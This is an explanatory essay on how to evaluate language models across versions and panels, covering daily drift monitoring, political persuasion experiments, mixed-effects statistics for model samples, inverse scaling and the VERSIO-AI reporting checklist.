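An evaluator can detect changes behind a name by repeatedly asking the same questions under the same conditions. LiveNerf, a small open-source project, does this daily for Claude Opus 5.5 to check the common complaint that companies weaken their models after launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the method and first results.

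LiveNerf first put 2,336 difficult questions to Opus 5.5, four times each. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on about 97% of them, and such questions are unlikely to reveal a small change. LiveNerf therefore kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right, and runs them every day with fixed prompts, marking and software.

Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. These differences are well within the noise. But the test can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more between ten-day periods, so it could have missed a smaller decline.

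To find out what the test would catch, NinjaHawk also changed the model or its settings on purpose.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | About −23% |

Accuracy alone couldn't reliably distinguish Opus 5 from Opus 5.5, so a stable score can't rule out a change of model. Answer length was more informative. A 23% cut in length would have reduced the median answer from 588 tokens to about 450, but the median stayed between 588 and 606 in all three periods. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't make a lasting switch to medium effort or to Opus 5 for these questions. We can conclude little from this about long conversations or programming projects, which the questions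 don't cover.

Choosing borderline questions brings in some that are borderline only because they are badly written. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept all of these questions in the test because removing them partway through would change the measurement. The wrong keys can't create a change on their own, but they can make a real improvement look like a decline.

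Evaluators also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. In the 2023 study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June snapshots. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers changed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs. Most of the 27% therefore came from differences between the snapshots.

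The same problem arises in daily tests of chatbots that search the web. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers partly on consistency. If a chatbot's answer changes from one day to the next, it may be running on a new model or it may have found a different web page. Asking each question several times a day would help to show which. The correct answer can change too, so an evaluator who keeps asking the same question about the pope or a benefit rate still has to update the answer key.

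### A standing record of political answers

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) proposes that researchers build systems to question many language models, daily or weekly, on a wide range of political topics and keep the answers. Without such a record, anyone who later studies whether chatbots affected an election can't find out what the chatbots were telling voters at the time.

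Monitoring could reveal changes like the one Chen and colleagues found in their 2023 drift study. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it mostly said that it had no personal opinions. A political scientist who tested only one of those versions would have described a chatbot that behaved very differently a few months earlier or later.

Political monitoring is harder than running LiveNerf because many political questions have no agreed answer. A monitor can still count refusals, check factual claims such as voting deadlines, and measure how much the wording changes between dates. It should also query the apps that voters use, on free plans and from several places, since chatbots may tailor answers to the user. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that doing this across many models, countries and languages would be costly. A cheaper programme could begin with the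 default free assistants and a few hundred questions, but it would have to start before an election because nobody can collect the old answers afterwards.

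## The persuasion experiments: testing 19 models to estimate a trend

Asking one product the same questions every day shows how that product changes, but to learn whether more powerful models in general are better at a task, evaluators need a model panel, a deliberately chosen set of models given the same test under the same conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 19 models to study what makes chatbots persuasive. The study included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025.

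Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. If the final ratings of people who talked to a model are 9 points higher than the control group's, the model's persuasive effect is 9 points.

### Choosing models for their range

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether bigger models are more persuasive, so they chose models that differ widely in scale. They measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3-beta, used about 64,000 times the compute of the smallest, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B. The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates.

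Nine of the 19 models are from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, five are Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1 models, four are from OpenAI and one is from xAI. None is from Anthropic or Google. (The paper also gives the total as 17, probably because it sometimes counts Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size as one.)

These models differ in post-training as well as scale. Post-training is the stage after initial training when developers turn a model into a chatbot, and each company does it differently and mostly in secret. If a large model persuades better than a small one, the cause could be its size or its post-training.

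To separate the two, the researchers took 12 open-weight models that had not yet been turned into chatbots and trained them all on the same 100,000 example conversations. Any trend among those 12 can't come from differences in post-training, though it could reflect differences in the initial training data. The researchers tested the other seven models as their developers had released them. They used one of these, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in all three experiments as a fixed point of comparison.

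### The effect of a tenfold rise in compute

| Models | Added persuasive effect per tenfold rise in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical chat training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among the models with identical training, bigger ones were clearly more persuasive. Among those that developers had post-trained themselves, the trend could be zero or nearly as steep as in the other group. There were only seven of these models, and their post-training differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

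The third experiment shows how much such models can differ at a similar scale. The last column below applies the overall trend of 1.59 points to each model's estimated compute.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect | Difference from GPT-4o (August 2024) | Difference predicted by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 points | | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.8 points | +3.1 | 0 |
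| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Grok-3-beta | 12 | 9.1 points | +0.4 | +1.7 |

An evaluator who tested only the newer GPT-4o and Grok-3-beta would have found that the bigger model was less persuasive. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, although they share a name and are thought to be the same size. On the overall trend, a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much compute.

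Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. The GPT-4o comparison supports this well. They also predict that a model with ten times the compute of the 2025 frontier would gain 1.59 points, and one with a hundred times would gain 3.19. These predictions are less well supported because they assume that a slope estimated mostly from open models also holds for frontier models, whose own slope might be zero.

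The models rank differently on accuracy than on persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but the share of its factual claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. A trend in one ability therefore can't substitute for a trend in another, even when both come from the same models and conversations.

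Elicitation also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Testing the small model only without this selection step would have understated what someone with modest resources could do with it.

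### Single messages and expert opponents

A year earlier, the same group had reported "sharply diminishing returns" to model size, which sounds like quite a different conclusion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed American adults messages of about 200 words written by 24 models. The two frontier models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

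The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 study, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters (a model's numerical weights) added about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, which is what the researchers meant by diminishing returns. The 2025 trend has the same shape, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 1.59 points. The two slopes aren't directly comparable because the first is per tenfold increase in parameters and the second is per tenfold increase in compute.

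The studies differ more in what they imply about a ceiling on persuasiveness. The smallest model in the 2024 panel had 70 million parameters and wrote messages that were often incoherent or off topic. When the researchers adjusted for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the assigned side of the issue, the effect of model size was no longer statistically significant. The slope may therefore have come largely from models too weak to do the task. Because the frontier models already met these criteria perfectly, the researchers expected persuasiveness to level off soon.

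They wisely limited that prediction to single messages, since a ceiling on persuasion in that format is weak evidence of a ceiling in conversation. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message.

The group's next study tested whether AI can persuade better than skilled people, so it needed strong models rather than a wide range. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used six: GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. On average, these models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

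In a final experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. The only AI model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most persuasive in the earlier experiments. Using the most persuasive model is a sound way to show what AI can do, and because the researchers tested it on a new task, luck in the earlier experiments wouldn't inflate the result. But the result doesn't show how much a typical chatbot would increase donations.

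Elicitation again made a large difference. Limiting the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds eliminated its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues treated the human persuaders as samples from larger groups. They estimated how much individuals within each group differ, and used that to calculate the chance that a new person from the group would be more persuasive than the average AI. That chance was below 0.1% for every group. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to AI models to predict how well an untested model will do.

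### Models as a statistical sample

A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that separates several sources of variation in a set of scores. For a panel that answers a shared set of questions, the simplest version is:

score of model m on question q = μ + a(m) + b(q) + e(m, q)

Here μ is the average score over all models and questions, a(m) is how much better or worse model m is than the average model, and b(q) is how much easier or harder question q is than the average question. The last term, e(m, q), covers everything else, such as a model being unusually good at one question. If these three terms have standard deviations A, B and E, and the panel has M models and Q questions, then:

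variance of the average score = A²/M + B²/Q + E²/(M × Q)

Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. An evaluator who gives one model a million questions will know almost exactly how good that model is but will learn nothing about how much it differs from other models.

Suppose one model scores 60% on 400 questions. The usual standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. If the claim is about models in general, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is √(12² + 2.4²), or about 12 points. The usual standard error is then about five times too small.

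The table extends the example to larger panels. Its figures are for the worst case, in which the 2.4-point error stays the same however many models take the test, because they all answer the same questions.

| Models tested | Standard error of the average | Spread when predicting the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 points | 17.1 points |
| 3 | 7.3 points | 14.1 points |
| 6 | 5.5 points | 13.2 points |
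| 9 | 4.7 points | 12.9 points |
| 25 | 3.4 points | 12.5 points |

Nine models give a fairly good estimate of the average. But testing more models never makes the prediction for the next one more precise than 12 points, because the models themselves differ by that much. Someone buying a particular model should therefore test it instead of relying on the average.

The evaluator must also estimate the 12-point standard deviation from the panel, and an estimate from a small panel is imprecise. If nine models have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 8 to 23. With three models, it runs from about 6 to 75, which is too wide to be much use. With one model, the evaluator can't estimate the standard deviation.

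How much models differ depends on the task. In the 2024 study of written messages, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 1 point between models of the same size, 2.3 points between political issues and 3.4 points between individual messages. An evaluator planning a similar study would gain more from adding messages and issues than from adding models.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to divide a budget, using simulated data in which language models mark short requests written by learners of English. It measures reliability with a coefficient that would be 1 if the choice of prompt, model and run did not affect the learners' ranking.

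| Markings per answer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one run | 0.74 |
| One model, one prompt, five runs | 0.78 |
| One model, four prompts, one run each | 0.84 |
| Two models, two prompts, one run each | 0.88 |

Four markings spread over two models and two prompts did better than five repeats of the same marking. The exact figures depend on the variation Kishore built into the simulation, but the general principle is that repeating a run reduces only the variation between runs.

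### Fixed or random

Statisticians call an effect fixed when a study is only about the particular items it includes, and random when those items stand for a larger population. The same panel of models can be treated either way. In Kishore's simulation, treating the models as fixed raises the reliability of a design with three models and four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores don't change, but the claim then covers only those three models.

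*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats models as fixed and questions as random. This is appropriate for the paper's purpose of ranking six named models, but it would not support a claim about how well language models in general do on the test.

Confusing the two is an old mistake. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested people on a few words and drew conclusions about a whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs, happens to get easier nouns, and finds that people are better at nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant, and testing more people would only make each researcher more confident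 in a result that comes from their choice of words.

Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests which ignored a source of variation could produce false positives at least ten times as often as they should. AI evaluators tend to make the reverse of the mistake Clark described, by asking many questions of a single model and generalizing to all the others.

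Ball and colleagues found that rewording a question can change a model's accuracy by more than the usual margin of error. They asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right 48% of the time with one wording and 76% with another that meant the same thing. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about 4 points. They conclude that this margin is a lower bound on the uncertainty whenever an evaluation leaves out other sources of variation.

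Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to benchmark questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions, and recommend that evaluators say which they mean. They also demonstrate a version of the mixed-effects model for right-or-wrong answers, using 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

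The choice between comparing models on the benchmark's questions and on the wider population of questions can change a ranking. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The guidance doesn't cover generalising from the 22 models to others. To do that, an evaluator has to treat the models as random too, which raises problems that treating questions as random mostly doesn't.

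### Objections to treating models as a sample

The formulas assume that the evaluator drew the models at random from a population, but in practice evaluators choose models that are famous, affordable or easy to run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises the further problem that it is unclear what a "representative sample" of language models would be, since there is no agreed way to classify them.

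This objection is strongest against claims about all language models, including future ones. It is much weaker if the evaluator defines a small target population. If tenants use ten models to ask about their leases, the evaluator can draw some of the ten at random, or test them all and eliminate sampling error between models. For a broader claim, the formula is still useful as a warning. A sample that isn't random could be further off than the formula predicts, so the 12-point error it gives for a single model is more likely to be too small than too large.

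Models are also related to one another. Companies train them on much of the same text, build new versions from old ones and sometimes train one model on another's answers. If the scores of any two models in a panel have a correlation of r because of what they share, the first term in the formula becomes:

A² × (1 + (M − 1) × r) / M

With nine models and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the error due to the choice of models is 8.9 points, compared with 4 if the models were independent. The nine models then give a less precise estimate than two independent models would. This is a concern for the persuasion experiments because nine of their 19 models come from one family, although the range of sizes within that family also makes the trend visible.

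Related models can also share a fault that makes them agree while all being wrong. Kishore built such a fault into the simulated markers by making every model reward longer answers. The models' combined marks still correlated well with human marks (0.88), and every standard check looked good. The fault showed up only when Kishore tested whether the gap between the models' marks and the human marks grew with answer length. Adding more models with the same fault would have made the marks look more reliable.

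An average can also describe no model at all, as Zhang objected about the pooled estimate for GPT-4. If five models score 30% and five score 90%, none of them scores the average of 60%. An average trend can have the same problem. *DEPART* (2026) tested seven models in 54 languages to see whether they do worse in languages whose words they split into more pieces. The effect differed between models and sometimes ran in opposite directions, so the overall average was close to zero. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that splitting words doesn't matter.

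The remedy is to publish each model's result next to the average. Researchers can also let the effect vary by model in their analysis, as *DEPART* does.

### Trends that reverse

A trend can also fail outside the range of models that researchers tested. A well-known example is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes, based on tests of models with up to 280 billion parameters.

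In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest.

| Pattern once PaLM was included | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Worse with size, then better (U-shaped) | 6 |
| Still worse with size | 4 |
| Better with size | 1 |

For more than half of the tasks, anyone who had extended the original downward line to larger models would have predicted the wrong direction.

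Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distraction. One task tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit, so the right answer is 9. A small model guesses, while a medium-sized one adds the numbers, gets 1,107 and answers 1. A large enough model should follow the instruction and ignore the sum. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and on this task even the largest PaLM model's accuracy hadn't recovered. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline, so part of the trend depended on the prompt.

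The problem can remain even when the curve is U-shaped, since on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. The curve can also be an inverted U. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' paper, reports that models first improved with size and then got worse on a test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is working on).

These models are long obsolete, and the results don't show how current ones do on the same tasks, but they show that a trend is most reliable between the weakest and strongest models in a panel. A prediction for a model with a hundred times the compute of any in the panel, like the persuasion study's, assumes that the trend doesn't change beyond the panel's strongest model.

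### Newer models on breast-ultrasound reports

Researchers may be tempted to use a model's release date as a substitute for its capability because the date is easy to look up. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models released between December 2024 and April 2026 on 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals. The seven tasks included finding errors in a report, judging from the written findings how suspicious a lump is, and recommending follow-up.

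Among the open-weight models, those from the latest release period did better overall, but individual models still differed substantially. A hospital that installed the newest one could therefore end up with a worse model than an older alternative. Models that could reason step by step also did better than the others on six of the seven tasks.

The type of task also mattered. Open-weight models were about as good as closed ones at spotting basic errors and recommending follow-up, but they were less accurate at judging how suspicious a lump was (41% compared with 49% when the report covered one kind of scan). Doctors judged this more accurately than the models, but experts rated the models' follow-up recommendations higher than the doctors'. A study of one model on one task could therefore have supported very different conclusions about AI and breast ultrasound, depending on the model and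 task chosen. Each model processed each case only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be noise.

### What a single model misses

Even the best model's score in a panel can understate what AI can do, because different models succeed on different questions. Suppose a test has ten questions. Model A gets questions 1 to 6 right, and model B gets questions 4 to 9 right. Each scores 60%, but together they answer nine of the ten correctly.

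Researchers have measured this gap for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, in areas including coding, medicine and factual accuracy. The Capability Frontier is their term for the best result that a set of models can achieve at each cost, assuming a perfect selector that always picks the right model for each question. Perfect selection cut the error rate by 54% compared with the best single model at the same cost. If the best model scored 80%, for example, the combination would score about 91%. Also allowing several attempts per question increased the error reduction to 82%. The combination could also match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

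Picking the best of many noisy answers inflates a score, as it did for developers who entered many variants on Arena. The researchers corrected for this, but the larger limitation is that the result assumes a perfect selector, which doesn't exist. A programmer can come close by running each model's code and keeping whatever passes the tests, but a tenant who gets three different answers about a deposit has no similar way to check them.

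The Capability Frontier is therefore an upper limit on what people can get from existing models, and the best single model's score is a lower limit. The gap between them matters most for claims that AI can't do something. Even if every model in a panel scores 60%, almost every question may be answered correctly by at least one model.

### Building a panel on a small budget

Most evaluators can't afford to test 19 models, let alone 44. A small panel can't usefully be a random sample, so it is better to choose each model for a reason. A good panel needs only five models: the frontier model, the most widely used model, a cheap model, an open-weight model and an older model, drawn from several developers.

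| Place in the panel | What it shows | Possible choice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | The best that AI can currently do | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Most-used model | What the public gets | GPT-6 Luna, the default on ChatGPT's free plan |
| Cheap tier from the frontier model's developer | How much the choice of tier matters | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Open-weight model from a third developer | Whether the result extends beyond the large closed models, in a form others can rerun | The strongest one the evaluator can run |
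| Older model | How much has changed | The frontier model from the evaluator's last study |

For the hypothetical lease test, five runs of 200 questions on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $400. One run on each of five models would cost no more, even if all five were as expensive as Fable, and would usually be more informative than running Fable five times. Tasks whose results vary a lot between attempts, such as long programming projects, are an exception and may need repeated runs.

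Evaluators should choose the models before seeing any scores. Otherwise they can easily drop a model that doesn't fit the pattern or add one that strengthens it.

Comparing the five models is more informative than averaging their scores, which wouldn't estimate anything useful because the panel deliberately combines strong and weak models. The gap between Fable and Haiku shows the effect of model tier within one company. The gap between the old and new frontier models shows progress, provided that both get the same prompts and reasoning effort. If the most-used model fails and the frontier model succeeds, the public isn't yet getting something that AI can do.

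Five failures are also weak evidence that no model can do a task. If five randomly drawn models all fail, up to 45% of the population of models might still be able to do it, at the 95% confidence level. With 19 failures, the figure is 15%. A small panel supports a negative claim mainly because it includes the frontier model, which is the most likely to succeed.

The older model needs the most planning, because its developer may withdraw it unless its weights are open. When a new frontier model comes out, the evaluator can add it and keep the previous one as the older model. Running both in the same round links the new results to the old ones, just as including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o linked the three persuasion experiments.

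In a study with human participants, even five models may be too many. If the budget covers only two, the frontier model and the most-used one are usually the best choice. They show what AI can do for people at its best and what most people are getting from it now.

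## VERSIO-AI and the rules for stating which models a claim covers

An evaluator who can test only one or two models can still draw a sound conclusion by stating exactly which models it covers. Researchers often leave this out, so Gringras and Salahshoor published a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI v1.2, with their Frontier Lag audit. They designed the checklist for studies that give an existing, named model a practical task, such as diagnosing patients from written cases.

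### The thirteen items

| Item | What researchers report | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's exact identifier | Confusing one snapshot or tier with another |
| 2 | The provider and how they reached the model | Taking a result from the API for a result from the app |
| 3 | The dates of testing | Guessing the model's distance from the frontier |
| 4 | The model's tier and why they chose it | Taking a cheap model for the developer's best |
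| 5 | Whether the claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary use, or one tier | Drawing a conclusion about the frontier from a weaker model |
| 6 | What they compared the model with, including its version | Calling a score a failure when people do no better |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | Blaming a model for a setting |
| 8 | The reasoning effort | Comparing one model at low effort with another at high |
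| 9 | Tools and access to documents | Taking a lack of web search for a lack of ability |
| 10 | The software around the model | Crediting the model with what the software did |
| 11 | The prompting strategy | Taking a poor prompt for a poor model |
| 12 | Sampling settings and runs per question | Taking luck for ability |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with caveats suited to a success or a failure | Turning one model's failure into "AI can't" |

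The first four items identify the model. An identifier such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 gives the generation, tier and release date, but not when the researchers used the model. When GPT-4o mini was released, it was 3 ECI points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By December 2024 it was 16 points behind o1, so a reader needs the test date to know how far behind the frontier the model was when it was tested.

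Items 7 to 12 describe the elicitation. Suppose a model recommends an outdated treatment because its training ended before a better drug came out. If the researchers had switched off web search, the error is weak evidence of how a hospital system that can look up current guidelines would perform. Readers can make that distinction only if the paper reports which tools the model had.

The remaining items connect the result to the conclusion. Under Item 5, a paper that tests gpt-5.4-mini fails if it presents the result as the frontier of AI, but passes if it presents it as what a widely deployed model can do. Item 6 matters because a score of 60% looks like a failure if the reader doesn't know that doctors scored 55% on the same cases.

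Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails Item 1, 5 or 7. They call these items the Core 3 and estimate that most papers could meet them in about 500 characters, or two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification gives a different rule: editors reject papers that fail Item 1 or 3. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules.

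A journal could reasonably require all four items. The test date takes only a few words, an editor can check it without judgement, and fewer than a fifth of the full texts in the audit included it. Item 5 is harder to enforce because an editor has to decide whether a conclusion fits a tier.

### What a checklist can't fix

Researchers can complete all 13 items of the VERSIO-AI checklist for a 2026 study of GPT-3.5 and still learn nothing about current models. The checklist makes this problem visible, but fixing it requires testing a better model. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that the checklist can't show whether an unreported setting would have changed the result.

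A complete report can still describe a bad test. The audit checked whether researchers described their prompting strategy, but it could not measure whether the prompt was good. A paper could pass Item 11 by stating "we used a single prompt without examples" even if a better prompt would have doubled the score. Publishing the exact prompt would let other researchers test whether a different one scores higher.

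VERSIO-AI also has no separate item on whether the test questions were in the model's training data. An older medical checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, covers this.

### Medical checklists and STREAM

*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists the six items in MI-CLEAR-LLM: the model's identity, the handling of randomness, the wording of prompts, their structure, any optimisation, and the independence of the test data. These overlap with much of VERSIO-AI's account of elicitation. None covers the model's tier or whether the conclusion fits that tier, so a paper could meet all six and still claim that "AI" fails.

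TRIPOD-LLM is much longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems that cover a paper from title to discussion. It extends a guideline for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that it leaves out the details that matter most when testing off-the-shelf models, such as the snapshot, test date and reasoning mode. But *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes a modular format for various research designs and tasks, so the guideline may cover more than that criticism suggests.

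STREAM is a standard for the reports that AI developers publish on their own models' dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with STREAM. Developers sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, and a detailed report lets outside experts look for mistakes. But they may be unable to repeat the test if the developer used a version of the model that it never released.

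Researchers now have many checklists to choose from. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) came out in February, and *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), which has 81 authors, followed in June. Someone who tests a chatbot on medical cases could reasonably ask which one to fill in. Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer that medical guideline groups add the missing items to their existing checklists, and that researchers use VERSIO-AI as a separate form only for studies that no other guideline covers. This is the better plan because a second form would mostly repeat the first.

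### How much researchers report

Ko and colleagues (2025) used MI-CLEAR-LLM to check 159 studies of language models in leading medical journals, published between November 2022 and June 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor give these results:

| Detail | Share of the 159 papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% |
| Training data cutoff | 54.1% |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% |
| Exact prompt | 49.1% |
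| Handling of randomness | 15.1% |
| Web access | 6.3% |

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies identified in October 2023 and found far worse reporting. Only one study fully described the model's version, and 36 gave none of the model's characteristics.

The two reviews probably set different standards for what counts as reporting the version. "GPT-4" is a version in one sense, but it doesn't identify a snapshot. The 159 papers also came from leading journals, and many were newer. The finding that 97% of papers report the version doesn't mean that readers can identify the model in 97% of them.

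Huo and colleagues also recorded why researchers chose their models, which few other reviews have done. Researchers gave no reason in 121 of the 137 studies (88.3%). Of the other 16, eight followed up earlier work, four mentioned where the model was available, and four mentioned whether it was open or closed. None of these reasons concerns the model's capability. Almost all the studies tested ChatGPT, so many researchers may have thought the choice too obvious to explain. Item 4 of VERSIO-AI would prompt them to explain it.

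### A study that identifies its models

Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, show that good reporting takes little space. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 common medical cases and 104 complex ones. A single table gives the provider, name and identifier for each of 22 entries, which cover 19 models because three appear with two reasoning settings each. The entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini also give the reasoning effort.

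The entry "chatgpt-4o-latest" is less useful because it has no date, so a reader can't tell which snapshot produced its results. The test date would narrow it down, which is another reason to report it along with the model identifier.

The table also helps readers catch a mistake. In one passage, Dinc and colleagues give a score for "Claude 3.7 Opus", which isn't among the models they list. They probably meant Claude 3 Opus, which is on the list. Without the table, a reader might have searched for a model they never tested.

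The paper's conclusion, that "leading LLMs show remarkable diagnostic accuracy in diverse clinical cases", is less precise than its methods because it gives no date. Someone who reads it in late 2026 will think of newer models than the ones from early 2025. The error does little harm here because newer models are likely to diagnose at least as well.

### One conclusion rewritten four ways

Gringras and Salahshoor use "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" as their example of an overbroad conclusion. Suppose it came from a study that gave GPT-4o mini 200 written cases in October 2024. The model got 40% right, and doctors got 70% of the same cases right. These numbers and the results in the table below are invented.

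| Scope | Rewritten conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model tested | "In October 2024, GPT-4o mini diagnosed 40% of 200 written cases correctly without reasoning or web search, compared with 70% for doctors." | The study as it stands, with the exact snapshot and prompt |
| Its generation | "The leading models of late 2024 diagnosed these cases less accurately than doctors." | The strongest models from several developers, each with good elicitation |
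| A trend | "From 2024 to 2026, the best models improved on these cases but remained less accurate than doctors." | At least three generations from the same tier, with the same cases and marking |
| All models | "No model can reliably tell two conditions apart from a description that fits both equally well." | An argument that applies to any model, including future ones |

The first version needs more careful wording but no new experiments. It also has to specify the cases, because the same model may do well on others. In the study by Dinc and colleagues, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly diagnosed between 76.7% and 83.3% of the common cases before seeing any test results, so the claim that GPT-4o mini "fails at clinical diagnosis" would be too broad.

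The second version could easily be false even if the first is true. On the complex cases with full test results, o1 at high effort was right 82.4% of the time. That score doesn't show how o1 would do on the 200 invented cases, but it is a good reason to test a stronger model before making a claim about a whole generation of models.

To measure the trend, the researchers would also have to keep the original cases private and report any change in reasoning effort or tools between rounds of testing.

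The general version is a different claim from the original, because no test of existing models could show that every future model will fail. The general claim depends on what information the description contains. Suppose 60% of patients who fit a description have condition A and 40% have condition B. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, and neither a better model nor a doctor can do better without more information.

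The results from Dinc and colleagues fit this explanation. On the complex cases, the best model's accuracy was 42.2% with only the patient's history and examination, 55.9% with basic tests, and 83.3% with specialised tests. These scores suggest that a study which withholds test results may understate what a model could do in a hospital. They don't prove that missing information caused the early errors, since a better model might have done more with the history.

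### Where the limitation belongs

Many readers see only the title and abstract, so they will miss a limitation that appears only in the discussion. Most titles have room for a date. For example, the title of METR's trial includes "Early-2025 AI". A study of one model can name it in the title, and a study of many can name the kind of model, such as "free chatbots in 2026".

The sentence in the abstract that states the conclusion matters most, because other people quote it. It should include the model or group of models, the date, and any setting that could plausibly reverse the result. Dinc and colleagues couldn't have fitted 22 identifiers into an abstract, but they could have written "19 models released between June 2023 and February 2025". The full list belongs in the methods, and the discussion can explain which findings a newer model might change.

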